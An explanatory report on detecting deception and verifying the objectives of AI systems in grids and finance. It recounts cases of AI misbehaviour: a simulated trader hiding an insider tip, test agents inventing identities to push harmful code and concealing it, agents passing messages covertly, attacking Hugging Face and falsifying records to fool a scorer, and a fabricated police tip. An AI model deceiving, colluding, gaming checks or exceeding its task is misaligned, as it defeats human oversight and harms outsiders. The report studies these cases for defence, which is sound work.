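# Detecting deception in AI systems that run critical infrastructure, and verifying their stated goals

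## AI in grids, banks and other critical systems, and what deception means there

Critical infrastructure is the set of services that a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and payments. Official lists differ between countries, though most include energy and finance. The operators of these services have used software to forecast demand and control equipment for decades. Some newer software also writes reports, answers questions and takes actions through other programs, and staff act on what it writes. To detect deception in such a system is to find out whether it misrepresents what it is doing, while verifying its goals involves checking that it pursues the goals stated by its maker or in its documentation.

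The company that operates an AI system often didn't build it. A developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the underlying model, a vendor may build a product around it, and a grid company or a bank buys the product. This limits how the buyer can check for deception, because several detection methods need access that only the developer has.

### Where AI sits in an industrial operator

Engineers divide an industrial operator's computer systems into operational technology (OT) and information technology (IT). OT is the hardware and software that monitors or moves physical equipment, such as breakers, valves and turbines. IT is the kind of computer system found in any office. The Purdue Model, still the common way to diagram how they relate, arranges both in levels, from the sensor on a machine up to the head-office network.

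Nine government agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, sorted uses of AI by these levels in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Their list includes both established and potential uses, so it shows where AI could be used but does not measure current use.

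| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Data for training predictive models; spotting significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control-room screens and the systems behind them, for one process | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
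| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that oversee a site or region, and archives of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

The AI in the upper rows of this table is mostly predictive. A model trained on past readings takes in new ones and outputs a number or a category. The bottom row includes language models, which take in and produce text, and agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools over many steps. According to CISA and its partners, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the OT network.

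The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT environments. Their reason is that a model can fabricate a plausible but false answer, and staff may then act on it. "Safety" in the guidance means physical safety, such as at a dam or a wastewater plant. The guidance is not binding, and read literally, it doesn't cover a model that only informs a person who then decides.

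That last case is the main concern here. A language model at level 4 cannot open a breaker, but its summary can influence a shift engineer who can. The agencies want a human in the loop, which helps to the extent that the human can find out what is going on without relying on the model.

### Who uses it today

The guidance's one concrete example for grids is that vendors now sell devices with built-in models that predict grid frequency dynamics. Frequency, which is 50 or 60 cycles a second depending on the country, drops when demand exceeds generation, so a model that predicts the drop gives the control room more time to respond. The agencies don't name a product or grid company, or give an adoption figure.

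AI use is easier to observe in finance. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a deployment that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, singled out as good practice. The firm, which the article does not name, keeps a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable, and its chatbot uses the list to flag people who may need a human adviser. The advisers presumably hear only about the customers the chatbot flags, and to that extent they depend on it to identify who needs help.

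Estimates of how many British financial firms use AI vary widely. An official survey in early 2025 found AI in 21% of finance and real-estate firms, against 16% of firms across the economy, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 86% of 196 respondents used AI, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports. Firm size probably explains much of the gap. Across the economy, larger firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, and the Bank's figures describe only the firms that took part. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share at 75%, but the respondents and questions changed between the two surveys, so the rise is only a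 rough indication of a trend.

Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire in the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that firms are willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding and messages to customers. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. Hong Kong's securities regulator found a lower deployment rate, 30%, when it surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that some of the agents there already do trading-related work. A typical agent in a bank today therefore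 advises people but doesn't move money itself, so any harm it caused would come from what it tells them.

Little is documented about where AI is used outside finance. In February 2026 FAR.AI, an AI-safety research organisation, brought together about 25 researchers to discuss deception. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that one discussion group concluded that no open record exists of where language models are used in high-stakes settings such as defence or infrastructure. This was the impression of a few specialists, not the result of a search. Finance has since become a partial exception because in November the FCA launched a resource that collects real-world examples of AI adoption by financial firms (FCA, 2026). But these examples fall well short of a register, and without one, people who build lie detectors have to guess where operators would use them.

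### One wrong number, five explanations

In a hypothetical case, a grid company runs a language-model agent at level 4. Every afternoon the agent reads exported plant data, outage notices and a demand forecast, then reports how much spare capacity the grid will have at the evening peak. Spare capacity here means generation that could come online within minutes if a power station failed. On Tuesday the agent reports 1,200 megawatts, but the true figure is 700. The control room believes it has enough spare capacity and buys no extra reserve. The wrong figure could have at least five different causes, and the control room can't tell which one occurred.

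The most mundane explanation is an error. The agent read the database at four o'clock, and an outage notice for a 500-megawatt unit arrived there at five. The agent calculated correctly from the data it had, and it has no internal information that contradicts the 1,200 figure. Predictive models go wrong in a related way when conditions move away from those in their training data, which CISA calls model drift.

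In a hallucination, the data are complete and the model makes something up anyway, such as a 500-megawatt battery site that appears in the report but in none of the inputs. In their research survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count this as a shortfall in capability, because the model gains nothing from what the reader does next. They recommend better data and calibration (making a model's confidence match how often it is right) for hallucination, and adversarial testing and causal analysis for deception, so an operator who confuses the two will choose the wrong remedy.

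Or the extra 500 megawatts may belong to a working plant that needs six hours to start. If the company told the agent to count every unit that is neither running nor broken, the agent followed its instructions, and the fault lies in a badly specified objective. The agent conceals nothing and will confirm to anyone who asks that it counts slow plants. But the line between a badly specified objective and deception is not always this clear. In reward hacking, a system exploits a loophole in its task to score well, and Chen and colleagues point out that the exploit sometimes works by misleading whoever assigns the score. Their example is a coding model that modifies the tests its code has to pass.

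With sabotage, the deceiver is a person outside the company. If an intruder alters the plant readings, the agent honestly reports false data. The intruder might instead use prompt injection, planting a sentence in a maintenance note that tells the agent to report at least 1,200 megawatts. The agent may then report 1,200 even though it calculated 700. A detector that looks inside the model might catch the second attack, but it would miss the first because the agent is reporting what it calculated.

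The system can also deceive without an intruder. Suppose the grid agent calculates a figure of 700 but reports 1,200, and the higher figure serves its aim. Perhaps the developer rewarded it in training for keeping reserve purchases low, and it learned to report whatever figure keeps them low. In general, a system deceives when it causes someone to hold a false belief through a statement or action that its own internal information contradicts, in a way that serves its aim. Leaving the broken unit out of the report without comment would also count. The grid agent is invented, but *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that current models readily deceive under pressure.

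Chen and colleagues offer a formal version, which they ground in the study of animal signals. A sender emits a signal Y, and a receiver forms a belief X and takes an action A. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. A brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
2. A is a rational response for someone who believes X.
3. X departs from what the sender itself believes.

In the grid case, Y is the report, X is the control room's belief in 1,200 megawatts, A is the decision to buy no reserve, and the gain is the agent's reward. This functional definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. Many philosophers would object that deception requires intent, and some researchers try to answer them by treating a model's written reasoning as evidence of intent. Chen and colleagues consider it uncertain whether such text amounts to genuine intention. The functional definition seems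 more useful to an operator, because a false report can cause the same blackout whether or not the agent intended to mislead.

The third condition requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's, but not to be false about the world. Suppose the agent calculated 700 but reported 1,200, and then a power station came back early, making 1,200 correct. The report was still deceptive, because the control room had a false belief about what the agent had found. Comparing reports with meter readings is useful, but neither a match nor a mismatch proves whether the agent was honest.

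Chen and colleagues also propose three observable marks of a strategic falsehood, for people who cannot see a system's beliefs. The falsehood becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does, which an experimenter can check by intervening. A grid company could look, for example, for overstatements that cluster month after month on days when reserve is expensive. These marks distinguish strategy from a stray hallucination that happened to help the sender. However, they are too broad, because a plain statistical model with a lopsided training target can show all three without ever having had grounds to disbelieve its output.

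### A wrong objective without a lie

Replace the agent with a forecasting model at level 3 that outputs one number, tonight's spare capacity. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model so as to make some penalty as small as possible, and that penalty is the model's objective in the plainest sense. Suppose the developer charges 9 points for every megawatt by which the forecast falls below the truth, because the company then buys reserve that it doesn't need. For every megawatt above the truth the charge is 1 point, because an overestimate costs nothing on most evenings. The forecast *f* with the smallest expected penalty is the one for which

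P(true capacity ≤ *f*) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

A perfectly trained model will therefore produce a figure that the grid falls short of on nine evenings out of ten. The model reliably overstates because its training rewards overstatement, and the control room buys less reserve as a result.

But a lie requires a statement and something inside the speaker that contradicts it. The forecaster outputs the number that scores best on the measure it was trained on, and it doesn't compute a more accurate figure and withhold it. Large neural forecasters are a slightly less clear case, since an inner layer may well encode something close to an unbiased estimate. Even then, the model doesn't output any claim that the number is its best estimate. The only statement anyone could call false is the on-screen label, "expected spare capacity", which a person at the vendor wrote. So for much of the AI at the lower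 Purdue levels, the question of lying hardly arises and a lie detector has nothing to detect. It is still worth asking whether the system has the right objective.

The stated objective is the aim given by the system, its documentation or its developer, here an accurate figure for spare capacity. The effective objective is the aim that best explains what the system does across all situations, including untested ones. For this forecaster, it is closer to keeping the reserve bill low. A hidden objective is an effective objective that differs from the stated one and that the system does not disclose when asked. Nobody can ask the forecaster about its aims, so its objective is wrong but not hidden in this sense, and an engineer with the training code can read the penalty. An agent built on a language model, however, can answer questions about its aims, and can answer them falsely. Its training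 also involves so much text and so many different rewards that an engineer cannot read its effective objective from any single line of code.

Employers have long faced a version of this problem. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in a November 2026 speech that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but that the risk of "principal-agent misalignment", where someone acting for you has different aims from yours, is not new. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability and did not call for new regulations, Legal 500 reports. The comparison with employees is fair but limited. A bank that suspects a trader can check the trader's records and ask questions, but it cannot look inside the trader's head. Somebody can look inside an AI model, although often not the bank.

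### What an observer can see, and how to score a detector

Every current language model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Many language models also write out some working before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought. In the grid case, it might contain the line where the sum comes to 700. Anyone can read the chain of thought, but the model produces it the same way it produces the report, so it may be incomplete or misleading. The activations are the computation itself, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

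An observer with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access adds its weights and activations. The chain of thought falls in between, since some developers show it to customers and others show a summary or nothing. At the FAR.AI workshop, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI argued that using a second model to check outputs has inherent limits. The second model has to be trustworthy and at least as capable as the first, it cannot reach knowledge the first doesn't express, and it may stop working once somebody optimises a model against it. FAR.AI develops white-box methods and so has a stake in the argument, but the point about unexpressed knowledge, at least, seems hard to dispute.

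Many operators have only black-box access to the models they use. A bank that calls a developer's model over the internet, for example, sees the text it returns but not its internal workings. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of industry respondents had internal workflows that run on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a handful of developers train. In the 2026 British survey, third-party systems made up 39% of all AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party systems. A firm has more than black-box access if it runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, on its own machines.

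Whatever its input, a deception detector usually produces a score, and a higher score means more suspicion. One common type is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a single property such as dishonesty. To use the score, someone must choose a threshold above which it triggers an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but also raises the false-positive rate, so a claim that a detector "catches 95%" means little without that rate.

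Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random deceptive case higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two deceptive reports score 0.9 and 0.6, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive report scores higher in five of the six possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. But to catch both deceptive reports, the operator must set the threshold below 0.6, and then the honest report at 0.7 also triggers an alarm, a false-positive rate of one in three. In a control room, where nearly all reports are presumably honest, that rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones. CISA and its partners already ask operators to know how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate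 of true positives.

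## Deceptive behaviour observed so far, in experiments and in real incidents

How many false alarms an operator should tolerate depends partly on how often AI systems deceive people. Nobody knows the general rate. The evidence consists of some experiments and a handful of incidents, and the best-known early experiment is set in finance.

### A simulated trader that hid an insider tip

In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described a simulated trading desk in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They told GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, that it was trading shares for a firm. It could check prices, place trades, exchange messages with colleagues and reason in a scratchpad before acting. The firm, the market and the colleagues existed only as text.

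The researchers then put the model under pressure. The manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed a better quarter, the model's own search for promising trades failed, and a colleague forecast a downturn. Another employee then told the model about an unannounced merger and warned that the manager would not approve of trading on it. After the trade, the manager asked the model to explain it.

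GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three runs out of four. In roughly nine out of ten of those runs, its report left out the tip and gave a respectable reason, such as market trends, so about two thirds of all runs ended in a deceptive report. When the manager asked outright whether it had known about the merger, the model usually denied it. This case was unusually easy to judge because the researchers could compare the reasons for the trade in the model's scratchpad with those it gave the manager.

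GPT-4 traded on the tip less often when it was under less pressure, when the stated risk of getting caught was higher, or when it had no scratchpad. Instructions that strongly discouraged illegal acts, and insider trading in particular, drastically reduced these trades. But these changes had much less effect on the cover-up, and when the model did make the forbidden trade, it still tended to hide the reason.

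No real manager was misled, and the researchers wrote every source of pressure. A scenario built to draw out deception can show that a model is capable of it, but the two-thirds figure doesn't estimate what would happen at an actual bank. The figure is also for a model released in March 2023. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Apollo, rebuilt the scenario for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and again obtained concealed insider trades. The behaviour therefore wasn't unique to GPT-4, although an independent result would be stronger support than a second one from the same organisation and the same script.

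### Traders that collude without saying anything

Unlike the simulated trader that lied in words, the trading programs that Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) do not use language. The researchers simulated a market in which several traders have some information about an asset's true value, and a separate learning algorithm runs each trader. Each algorithm keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each order size in each market condition. It places an order, then uses the resulting profit to revise the estimate. The algorithms cannot communicate, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

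Each trader who knows that the asset is cheap would like to buy a lot of it. Heavy buying pushes the price up, however, and shrinks the profit for everyone. Members of a cartel would therefore agree to buy less. Economists often measure how close a group has come to that outcome with

Δ = (π − π_competitive) / (π_cartel − π_competitive),

where π is the average profit the traders actually earn. A value of 0 means ordinary competition, and 1 means that they do as well as a perfect cartel. The algorithms ended up with profits above the competitive level.

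Dou and colleagues found two ways in which trading algorithms all come to avoid aggressive orders. When there is little random trading in the market, the price reveals when a trader has ordered too aggressively. The algorithms learn to respond with aggressive orders of their own for a while, which makes the original trader's strategy unprofitable. In a noisier market, an aggressive order sometimes loses a lot of money by bad luck. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops trying it, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Because the algorithms all learn with the same bias, they all end up trading too cautiously.

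Each program's stated objective is to maximise its own profit in competition with the others. The group's behaviour is best explained by an aim closer to maximising joint profit, though no program computes joint profit. In the noisy market, the behaviour amounts to a shared learning error, and it's doubtful whether that should be called an aim. Other investors lose money through worse prices, but no one has told them anything false, so here too a lie detector would have no lie to detect.

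Dou and colleagues could see the collusion because they had built the market and could calculate the competitive profit for comparison. A regulator watching a real exchange has to estimate that profit. The modelled market was a financial one, but the same presumably holds for wholesale electricity markets, where the same generators bid against each other every day.

### Invented identities in a British cyber test

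The 2026 incidents also began as tests or automated exercises, but they reached people and organisations outside them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, measures how well new models can attack computer systems. It gives an agent a simulated network and a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Seven models took part in the runs, but 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

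In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. After someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American, AISI regarded this as its clearest example of an agent acting in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically instructed to.

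Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish by means the wisher never wanted. The label fits because the agent was pursuing the goal the testers had set, to solve the challenge. It misrepresented who it was and what its code did, but AISI doesn't suggest that it was secretly pursuing another goal, so this was attempted deception without a hidden objective.

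Much of the set-up was artificial. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could only succeed by going beyond the task. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

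The figure of 10 in 122 should not be read as a failure rate, because the runs were not independent. The actions came mainly from one long line of activity, and one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The models also differed widely. Nine of the ten runs were by Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total, and one was by GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35.

It is also unclear how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to AISI's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). If it treated the maintainer as a character in an exercise, its behaviour is a poor guide to how it would act in a job it believed was real (models can sometimes tell when they are being tested). Whatever the agent believed, the maintainer saw what appeared to be several people supporting the code, when a single agent was behind them all.

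AISI was first alerted by its general security monitoring, not by reading what the agent wrote. On the morning of 28 July, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff found the harmful submission soon afterwards and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, about three days after the activity had begun. A full review of the runs, part automated and part manual, found the rest.

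### Falsified records in the Hugging Face incident

Earlier the same month, OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a string of data as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used this channel, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely hoping to learn how the benchmark was scored.

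OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was on contract from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents quickly worked out the proof string without solving the task. The agents concluded from the benchmark's published description that an automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a string obtained in the wrong way, so they began falsifying the record.

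At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%, contained falsified entries. In one, the record showed a command with a different word from the one it should have output, because that command had never run. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials like this one, and no case in which an agent had used a falsification to pass off a fake solution. A larger share of agents, at least 20% and around half by a looser count, wrote about tampering with their records.

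The falsifications misled nobody, because OpenAI had not implemented the transcript scorer they were meant to fool. An agent could have scored full marks just by submitting the string. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding anything from humans, though some attached bland, false descriptions to harmful files they submitted to Hugging Face. They also did not seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, which often laid out the plan to fool the scorer.

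In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 was less likely to trade on the tip when the stated risk of getting caught was higher. The agents here, by contrast, responded to an expected check by working to defeat it. They were far more capable than GPT-4 and had days to work, which may explain some of the difference. Still, an operator can't assume that announcing a check will deter an agent.

The incident also comes closer than the British one to a departure from the stated objective. The instructions required each agent to use the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents instead pursued a passing score by any route, and many wrote that they knew the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. It is unknown whether they would have admitted this if a person had asked.

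The test conditions were far from those of an ordinary deployment. OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unusually persistent research model that the company did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. OpenAI also chose which transcripts to hand over, finding most of them by searching for agents that had used the message channel and the rest by searching for signs of the intrusion. The 7% therefore describes agents that were already cooperating to cheat, and is not an estimate for the tens of thousands launched.

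The true share within that group is probably somewhat higher. The transcripts were so long that the researchers handed most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It missed some falsified entries that the researchers later found themselves. It also described one of the misleading submissions to Hugging Face without making clear that the submission was deceptive. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but are not confident they would have caught one. More skilful tampering would have been harder to find. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

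An early sign of trouble came on 4 July, when the agents' traffic caused an outage in an internal OpenAI system. The company investigated, paused some evaluations, wiped the messages that agents had left in the system, and restarted the experiments on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face escalated on 11 July and ended two days later, when Hugging Face cut off access. The count of falsified records came from the search through the transcripts weeks later.

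### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Late on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the text, in which the sender said they had seen someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page contained no description of a suspect.

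The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Unlike the two cyber incidents, this one involved no impossible task and, as far as the published accounts show, no pressure. The artificial part of the setup was an automated process that directed a model to live websites with no person checking what it sent.

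The website marked the tip as spam and detectives never received it, so nobody at the police department noticed it or was misled. Anthropic came across the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The department called the delay unacceptable.

Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic, having read the transcript, believes Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis could change its view. That seems plausible, because under the functional definition a deceptive signal must benefit the sender, and it's hard to see how the model benefited from a murder tip with the name and contact fields left blank. If so, the tip is closer to a hallucination, like the invented battery site in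 the grid report, than to the trader's cover story. However, Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder description, and outsiders can't check it without the transcript. The police objected to the fabrication whatever the reason for it, and control room operators who had acted on a made-up figure would probably object too.

### No documented case in a grid or payment system

There is no documented case of an AI system that runs a power grid or a payment system misrepresenting its objective. None of the 2026 incidents above involved such a system. AISI also sees no clear indication that conduct like that in its tests has occurred outside testing, but it was commenting on its own incident, not reporting a survey of infrastructure.

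How reassuring the clean record is depends on how likely anyone would be to notice an incident. One reason for the record is that few systems have had the opportunity, since operators still seldom give agents broad autonomy, at least in British finance. But even developers, who hold full transcripts, have trouble finding incidents in their own tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that its first search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which dated from January and was found only in August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A grid company that buys a finished product may not hold the transcripts. If its agent overstated spare capacity and someone later spotted the wrong figure, staff would most likely record a data error and not investigate further.

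Some of the conditions behind these incidents are specific to cyber testing. An operator would not normally switch off a model's safeguards, ask it to break into something and leave it running for days with a way onto the open internet. Other conditions could arise in any control room or bank. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, and office work produces such tasks without anyone designing them. For example, the grid agent might have to deliver a capacity figure by five o'clock even though the outage notices haven't arrived. An honest agent would report that it can't calculate the figure. But if the software rejects a blank field, the agent has a reason to invent a figure, which would look the same on the screen as a calculated one.

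## Why passing tests does not establish a system's objective

Before buying an agent, an operator can test whether it would invent figures. Staff give the agent a few hundred situations, compare what it does with what it should do, and accept it if the results are good. Such tests catch many bad systems, and any operator should run them. But to treat a good result as proof of the agent's objective, the operator has to make three assumptions, any of which can be false even if the other two are true: that no other objective would have produced the same behaviour, that the tests included situations in which another objective would show, and that the agent acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

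In a hypothetical case, a grid company buys a dispatcher, a program that decides hour by hour when a large battery charges and discharges. According to its documentation, the dispatcher's objective is reliability, meaning that as few customers as possible lose power. But the vendor takes a share of what the battery earns from trading, so the dispatcher's effective objective could instead be to increase the vendor's revenue.

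### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

A developer might train the dispatcher by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives points, called rewards, for the results. The situation at a given hour, such as the charge level and the price, is the state *s*. An action leads to a new state *s′*, and the reward function *R* sets the reward for that step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The best policy earns the highest total reward over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step it lies in the future. The developer starts with *R*, and the algorithm searches for a good policy. To verify an objective from behaviour, an operator has to infer *R* from the policy, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning.

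Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), derived which rewards fit a policy if that policy is the best one. In their basic case there is a finite number of states, each with its own reward, so *R* is a list of numbers. Let *P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and *P_a* the same table for some other action *a*. The policy is optimal exactly when

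(*P* − *P_a*)(*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

holds in every state and for every alternative *a* (*I* is the identity matrix). The part (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* lists how many points the policy collects on average from each state onward. The inequality therefore requires that a single departure from the policy never leads, on average, to a more valuable state.

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the one observed. If two lists of rewards each make the observed policy optimal, so does their sum, and so does either list multiplied by any positive number. One policy therefore fits infinitely many objectives. Ng and Russell suggested choosing among them by preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin, and simple rewards over complicated ones. These are sensible tie-breakers, but they are assumptions the analyst adds, and nothing in the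 observed behaviour supports them.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), studied changes of the form

*R′* = *R* + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where Φ assigns any number you like to each state. Suppose Φ is 10 points for each megawatt-hour in the battery. Under *R′* the dispatcher gains about 10 extra points for every megawatt-hour it stores and loses about 10 for every one it releases, and an engineer who read *R′* might think that the developer had built a hoarder. Over a long run, however, the extra terms cancel:

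[γΦ(*s₁*) − Φ(*s₀*)] + γ[γΦ(*s₂*) − Φ(*s₁*)] + γ²[γΦ(*s₃*) − Φ(*s₂*)] + … = −Φ(*s₀*).

Every later charge level appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains depends only on the charge at the start, which is the same for every policy, so the best policy under *R* is also the best under *R′*, in any market and any weather. (Developers add such terms because they can speed up learning, so a half-trained dispatcher might still behave differently under the two rewards.)

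An operator can ignore the difference between two objectives if they lead to the same actions in every situation the system could meet. On an ordinary day, reliability and revenue both lead to charging at night, when power is cheap and plentiful, and discharging in the evening, when it is expensive and scarce, so logs from ordinary days fit either objective. In a shortage they can lead to different actions, so the difference matters. The inequality also contains the table *P*, which describes one particular grid and market. A reward that fits the dispatcher's behaviour today could lead to quite different behaviour after the market rules change.

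All of this assumes that the dispatcher pursues its objective perfectly, but real systems make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split a system into a reward *R* and a planner *p* that turns the reward into a policy π, which describes the system's behaviour, so *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees only π. A perfect planner given a suitable *R* produces the same π as a planner that always picks the worst action given −*R*. A planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π is compatible with any reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal unless the observer assumes something about how rational the system is.

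Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of a system's behavior does not establish its objective. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that expresses it. Negating both the objective and the way the system pursues it leaves the predicted behavior unchanged, and the two extra minus signs add almost nothing to that length. Explanations that nobody would accept are about as simple as the sensible one, and may well be simpler.

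The perverse explanations predict exactly the same actions as the sensible one, but the difference between them starts to matter when the system changes. Suppose the dispatcher leaves the battery half full every Friday evening. The planner may have a fault, or the objective may give some weight to holding charge on Fridays, and the logs fit both explanations. An update with a better planner will fix the problem if the planner is at fault, but if the objective is at fault, it will make the dispatcher pursue that objective more effectively. The proof applies to an operator who has only the logs. In practice an operator often knows more, such as how the vendor trained the dispatcher, and that can justify an assumption about the dispatcher's competence.

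### Twenty hours in a year

Suppose the grid runs short of power in 20 of the year's 8,760 hours, and the two objectives call for different actions only then.

| Hours | Number per year | If the objective is reliability | If the objective is the vendor's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,740 | Charge when power is cheap, discharge at the evening peak | The same |
| Scarcity | 20 | Discharge into the local grid | Sell to a neighbouring grid that pays more |

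The operator tests the dispatcher on 200 hours, picked at random from last year. Each scarcity hour has a chance of 200 in 8,760, about 2.3%, of landing in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all 20 is roughly

(1 − 200/8,760)²⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A dispatcher that serves the vendor in every scarcity hour of the year will therefore get a perfect score about 63% of the time.

That figure is, if anything, too low, because shortages cluster. If the 20 hours fall on four evenings and the operator tests the system on eight whole days (192 hours), the chance of missing all four evenings is about 91%.

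A standard rule bounds the failure rate of a system that has passed every test. A system that fails each test with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 200 tests the bound is 1.5%, which allows up to 131 bad hours a year. The true rate in the example is 0.23%, and lowering the bound to that rate would take about 1,300 tests without a failure.

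The rule applies only if the tests resemble the conditions in service. If last year was mild and next winter has a longer shortage than any on record, the bound doesn't apply to that shortage, however large *n* was. The tester must also be able to recognise a failure. In the log, a sale to the neighbouring grid looks like any other discharge unless someone checks where the power went.

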